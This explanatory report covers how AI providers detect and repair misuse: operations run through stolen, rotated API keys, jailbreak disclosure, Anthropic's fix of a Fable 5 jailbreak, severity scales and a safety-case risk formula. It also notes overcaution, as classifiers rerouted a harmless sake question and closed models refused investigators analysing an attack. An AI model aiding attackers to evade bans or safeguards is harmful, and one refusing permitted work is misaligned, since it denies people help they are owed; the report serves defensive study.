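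The later analysis by Guru and colleagues shows why such an operation is hard to pick out. They counted the techniques that banned users had asked Claude to help with. GTG-1002 used 30, which was above the median of 16 but comparable to dozens of users they rated medium risk. Several low-risk users had more. GTG-1002 stood out in how its program linked the techniques together, which a monitor can recognise only by examining the sessions jointly.

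### Other operations that providers have disclosed

In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 targets, and took from a single campaign-management platform about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic eventually disrupted the campaign.

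Influence operations can give providers more time, because the people running them often use AI to plan a campaign and write its material before publishing anything. Anthropic traced about 70 false news websites to one account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real readers had reacted to most of them when Anthropic removed the account. The removal may have made little difference, since many such campaigns fail to find an audience anyway. The case was also easier than a distributed attack because the whole network depended on one account and shared web infrastructure.

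OpenAI has had similar trouble with people who return or use several models. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that came back after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. The 2026 report of the same name adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example.

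AI companies found some operations because the people behind them were careless or because outsiders helped. OpenAI connected a group of malware-writing accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who were posting evidence of their work on Telegram. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of an influence operation who asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group. More careful attackers would leave fewer of these clues.

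### Why these cases give no detection rate

A provider can't calculate what share of operations it catches without knowing how many it misses. Published reports include only operations the provider found, and usually not all of those. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, which could be nearly all the networks on its service or a small fraction of them.

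The published cases are not a random sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones for its 2026 report and that they are not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues selected the 832 banned accounts they studied because Anthropic had enough detail about the accounts' activity. Accounts that Anthropic banned quickly or that left few records are probably underrepresented.

Trends in these figures are also hard to interpret. Among the 832 accounts, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

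A provider could roughly estimate what share of operations its monitor catches by comparing the monitor's findings with those of an independent source. Suppose the monitor finds 40 operations in a year and outside investigators report 20, and the monitor had already found 10 of those. If the outsiders' cases were typical, the monitor's recall would be about 50%, and there would have been about 80 operations in total. But outsiders probably find the most conspicuous operations, which the monitor also finds most easily, so the true recall could be much lower.

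Planted operations would give a more reliable answer. The provider could hire a team to run harmless imitations of real attacks through ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who handle the alarms, and record how many the staff caught and how quickly. The team would need to use fresh accounts, resellers and several providers, as real attackers do, because a test run entirely from a few long-standing accounts would leave out the hardest part of the problem.

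## From success rates to risk: repair, safety cases and displacement

Even a provider that knew exactly how often attacks succeed would not know how much harm they do. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and reports it, and the developer blocks it within a week. Now suppose a criminal group finds the same jailbreak instead and uses it quietly for three months. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, but the harm depends on who finds the jailbreak, how long it keeps working, and how much the model's help adds to their chance of doing damage.

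An AI researcher published what they called a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic disputed the label. The company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The published method only got the model to continue after it had refused, and separate classifiers guard against the worst uses. Microsoft similarly judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone, according to Business Standard. This is a sensible way to judge danger, but a company that decides for itself which jailbreaks count can also choose a definition that excludes its own failures.

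### How Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how one gap was found and fixed. Anthropic released the model on June 9. Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government, which had learned of Amazon's report, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

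Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

Anthropic argues that the break added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the suspension disrupted far more work than the jailbreak put at risk. Anthropic has the most to gain from this mild reading, although it says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations on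 it.

The fix made the classifier flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks something inside the margin, but the attacker still has to get past the rest of it to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak. The margin also makes the model less useful to ordinary customers. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed him to an older model.

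### Whom a finder can tell

Within days, Amazon's finding reached people who could act on it. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such route, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a legal form, neither of which lets a researcher describe a jailbreak method.

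OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

There is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it helps attackers. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, and inform governments and other affected companies at any time. Without an acceptable way to disclose a jailbreak, some finders will publish it anyway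 and others may sell it, so more attackers will get it before the developer can respond.

Developers may also leave a report unanswered because a written record that they knew about a danger could help someone who later sues them for negligence.

Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it started after the suspension, is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, share it with other companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure, rather than a difference in risk, led Anthropic to open this channel while keeping the one for weapons closed. That is plausible, since the programme started so soon after the government intervened.

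A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of flaws in AI systems, grade them, warn every affected developer at once, and publish how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988, passing reports to affected companies and publishing advisories once they have fixed the flaw. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, although developers can choose to ignore them.

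AI companies can also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that the Forum had set up a mechanism for this, and named six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He did not list SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests.

### Fixing a class of attacks from a few examples

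Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, it can train its model and filters on the example. An attacker can change the wording, so the developer also has to generate variations and train on those, much as Anthropic did when it built its first classifiers. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's repair in under three weeks supports their view, at least for a narrow technique and a developer willing to accept more false positives.

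Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure whether such repairs work. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer creates several variations, gives each to a different red-teamer and observes how much more use each red-teamer can get from their variation while the daily updates continue. This produces many trials from one rare discovery. Without a method like this, a test lasting a few days would include too few updates to show anything.

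Fast retraining shortens the time each jailbreak works but doesn't stop people from finding new ones. Nasr and colleagues broke a defence trained on past attacks 96% of the time once they adapted to it. The reduction in risk from repair therefore depends on how quickly the developer closes gaps compared with how quickly attackers can find and use them.

### Which gap to fix first

Developers disagree widely about which jailbreaks are urgent. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak to one company, the company replied that the fix was "not on our roadmap", while another company gave the same kind of output its highest priority.

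After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the model's help take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does the technique work?
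- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a level between 0 and 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores on such a scale is roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities, which makes sense because a jailbreak that is twice as useful to twice as many people is about four times as dangerous. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly, but they cannot lower it.

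Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can do, and it can fall even if the safeguards don't improve.

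In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework, which uses nearly the same four factors and also covers only cybersecurity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, the standard rating system for software vulnerabilities. The Forum invited comments until December 21. A common scale should make it harder for one company to ignore what another treats as an emergency, but it doesn't determine who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast about withstanding tests, which gives them a reason to grade their own failures leniently.

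### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A severity score ranks jailbreaks against one another, but to decide whether a model is safe enough to offer, a developer needs an estimate of the total risk. Engineers in other industries set out such an estimate in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British defence ministry, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper describes two kinds of safety case for AI misuse. The developer can argue that the model cannot do serious harm or, once it can, that the safeguards keep people from using it that way.

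Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, wrote an example of the second kind. Their hypothetical developer has to show that a model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year, and collects three kinds of evidence to do so.

1. **Red-team effort.** This is the time testers need to get harmful requests answered. They may choose the easiest requests first, which a real attacker often can't, so the test should err on the side of caution.
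2. **Bans.** The developer adds time for each ban the testers would have received. A separate team works out how much by trying to evade the identity checks.
3. **Response time.** The developer promises to correct any dangerous weakness within one month, by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access.

The first two feed a formula for the yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

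Here *a* is the number of serious attempts per year and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how likely an attacker is to invest time *t*, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after that much time. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who invest different amounts of time. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the protected model and for a world without any model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

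Safeguards enter the formula as a delay. Suppose an attacker with an unrestricted model would make two requests a day and finish 40 requests on day 20. If evading the safeguards for those 40 requests adds 30 days, the attacker finishes on day 50. Attackers who give up before then complete fewer than 40 requests.

The one-month promise needs its own justification, because the developer's estimate is out of date as soon as someone posts a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated that case with their example settings, and the yearly risk took three months to exceed the permitted level because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. A developer that reacts within one month would therefore be in time. They acknowledge that a month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

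### The sum with numbers in it

A shorter version of the formula makes it easier to see which inputs matter:

added risk per year = attackers × chance of getting through in time × added chance of success × harm per success

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 50 people a year seriously attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage. Each has a 1% chance of success without the model and 3% with its full help, so the model adds two percentage points.

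Attackers can get through in two ways. Some search for a jailbreak themselves. The red team needed 60 hours to find one and would have lost 15 accounts on the way, each of which takes eight hours to replace, for a total of 180 hours. Only 2% of attackers would persist for that long. The others depend on jailbreaks that somebody posts online. This happens twice a year, and the developer takes 11 days to close each gap, so a public jailbreak works on 22 days, or 6% of the year. If attackers need the model only briefly and at a random time, about 8% get through one way or the other:

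50 × 0.08 × 0.02 × $1 billion = $80 million per year

Changing one thing at a time gives these results:

| What changes | Chance of getting through in time | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | $80 million |
| Nobody can find a jailbreak alone, however long they search | 6% | $60 million |
| Replacing a banned account takes one hour instead of eight | 15% (if 10% of attackers would persist for 75 hours) | $150 million |
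| The developer closes public jailbreaks in one day | 2.5% | $25 million |
| The developer takes 90 days | 50% | $500 million |
| Every attacker waits for the next public jailbreak | 100% | $1 billion |

With these numbers, response time affects the risk more than anything else the developer controls. Closing public gaps within a day would reduce the risk by more than two-thirds, while preventing all private searches from succeeding would reduce it by only a quarter. Until the developer blocks it, a public jailbreak helps every attacker, not just the one who found it.

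Bans also matter, but Gleave considers them weak at present because resellers provide new accounts so cheaply. He notes that Anthropic blocks accounts from China, but everyone he knows there has an account. He would require a minimum deposit for each account, which would make replacements expensive without requiring customers to prove their identity.

The last row gives the same risk as having no safeguards because the average number of open days doesn't matter when attackers can wait for one. Clymer and colleagues exclude this behavior by assuming that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts people make or when they make them. Fast repair still works against patient attackers if the harmful project needs the model for longer than the gap lasts. Someone who needs ten days of help can finish during an 11-day gap but not during a one-day gap, unless they save their questions and ask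 them all at once.

The other three inputs are harder to know and mostly outside the developer's control. If the harm could be ten times smaller or larger than assumed, the result could be anywhere from $8 million to $800 million, and the number of attackers may be just as uncertain. These errors cancel out when a developer compares two safeguards against the same attackers. For example, closing gaps in a day cuts the risk by the same proportion whether an attack causes $100 million or $10 billion in harm. The calculation is therefore much more useful for choosing what to improve than for declaring a model safe.

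Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that choosing the most cautious value for every parameter would burden companies with false warnings. It also covers only novices, so the developer has to argue separately that the AI system adds no serious risk through anyone else. That would be hard to claim for a system that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

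### A common standard for biology

Two developers who follow this method might get results that can't be compared, because each would choose its own requests, testers and permitted level of risk. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to address this.

Companies would report results on shared tests for each type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless questions. They would also report how easily testers got past the safeguards and how capable the model was afterwards. That capability is needed to calculate the added chance of success in the risk sum, and a plain attack success rate doesn't measure it.

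The report also recommends assessing each major way a company offers a model separately, which would close a loophole. The life scientists whom Anthropic investigated in May 2026 used Claude through a service that kept no records, so a good result for monitoring on Anthropic's own website would have revealed little about their access. The report further recommends that companies state how their safeguards will get stronger as models become more useful for biology, and that they give vetted researchers access under closer oversight.

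GovAI's report also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results for filters, access controls and later monitoring into a judgement about which attackers a system can withstand. That would be more useful than a single pass mark, since a system that can stop a novice may still fail against a state laboratory. But the report notes that current evaluations mostly test the model and omit access controls and monitoring, so evaluators would have to develop tests for those before they could assign a level with much confidence.

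### When a refused attacker goes elsewhere

Even a perfect estimate for one company's model can overstate how much its safeguards protect the public, because a person whom Claude refuses may try Grok. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that anyone could break two leading models for under $300.

The loss from this displacement is easy to estimate if the inputs are known. In the invented example, the developer closed gaps within a day and so cut its own added risk by $55 million, from $80 million to $25 million. Suppose 60% of the attackers it turned away moved to another model, got past that model's safeguards, and received help that was 70% as useful. Then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the removed risk would return, and society would gain about $32 million. If all of them switched and received equally useful help, society would gain nothing.

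Even if every company strengthened its safeguards, attackers could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download. When an attacker runs a model on their own computer, the developer can't filter inputs, ban accounts or search logs, and the attacker can train the model to stop refusing. Gleave says FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He expects misuse to move to these models if US companies all adopt the best safeguards.

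An attacker who switches to an open model also has to accept a weaker one, but the gap is shrinking. AISI's *Blog* reports that in cybersecurity the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If it stays at its current size, safeguards on a leading closed model keep a new hacking ability from determined attackers for roughly half a year.

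How much a half-year delay helps depends on how people use it. In that time, a software company can find and fix many flaws with the same model that attackers want, so the delay prevents real harm. But Gleave says hospitals can take more than a year to install security updates, so the delay would end too soon for them.

Displacement is weakest where the leading model can do something that no other model can, because a refused attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. The severity scales use the same comparison to measure capability gain. Safeguards therefore do the most good on a developer's newest model and gradually become less valuable as other models catch up, just as a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell became less severe.

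Closed models also differ from one another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with time for only one attempt should clearly prefer Gemini. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 95% for Gemini and 51% for Astra, so the relative advantage of switching to Gemini shrinks as attempts increase. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

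Developers of open-weight models could leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. OpenAI did this for its open model gpt-oss, and Gleave is optimistic about the method. He says it hasn't become standard because companies are reluctant to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. AISI tested it on open models for proteins and found that it worked well and left other abilities intact. AISI also found that someone who downloads the model might be able to undo the protection by fine-tuning.

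### How much to expect from safeguards

Gleave worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade and for most of that time thought the problem was unsolvable. He is now more hopeful about protecting closed models, and believes that defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over a long conversation. Someone attacking an image classifier only has to add noise that people can't see, while someone attacking a chatbot needs it to understand the harmful goal and keep helping for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. Gleave finds that a jailbroken model usually still writes about the harmful plan in its reasoning, so his first layer would be a monitor that reads that reasoning.

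Gleave's optimism is compatible with UK AISI's record of breaking every system it has tested. He thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's layers but would need weeks. UK AISI has often needed only hours, though it had inside information and didn't risk being banned.

Gleave is pessimistic about filtering requests that both attackers and defenders make. Writing a program that hides inside an operating system is not very different from writing an ordinary driver, and a filter that blocked both would be useless to programmers. Blocking such requests also harms defenders. According to Gleave, closed models refused to help OpenAI's investigators analyse the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so they used an open-weight model instead.

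UK AISI's researchers treat safeguards as engineering work that is never finished. Clymer and colleagues write that a safety case is "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", because attackers, models and the rest of the world keep changing. In the invented example, a developer that let its response time grow from 11 days to 90 would increase the risk more than sixfold without changing the model, and an approval given at launch would not account for that increase.

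Vassilev's goal of making new attacks too expensive for attackers is realistic against novices but less so against states, which can pay far more. He accepts that the effort may be costly and provide only partial security, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. Displacement makes the goal harder to reach because attackers can switch to a model that is cheaper to break. Raising the cost of breaking Claude to $1 million would not deter someone who can do the same job with a model that costs $58 to break.

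Others think companies' own safeguards can't be enough where a single successful attack could kill many people. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy paper, objects that developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection those models need. It proposes that the government define hazard levels, as it does for nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards required at each. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. Such rules could force the US developer with the weakest safeguards to catch up, which would reduce displacement between closed models. They would have less effect on open-weight models, most of which Gleave says come from China. He thinks the two countries could plausibly agree on common safety standards and enforce them by making access to each other's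 markets conditional on meeting them.

The remaining option is to make attacks less damaging even when a model helps with them. This lowers the chance of success or the harm in the risk sum, and it works against every attacker, including one running a model on their own computer. Clymer and colleagues suggest, for example, using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them. Gleave expects this to work better for computers than for people, because programmers can rewrite vulnerable software in safer languages but, he says, nobody can do the same to the human genome to make it resist viruses. A developer therefore has stronger reasons to accept false refusals in biology than in cybersecurity, where they also slow the people making the repairs.
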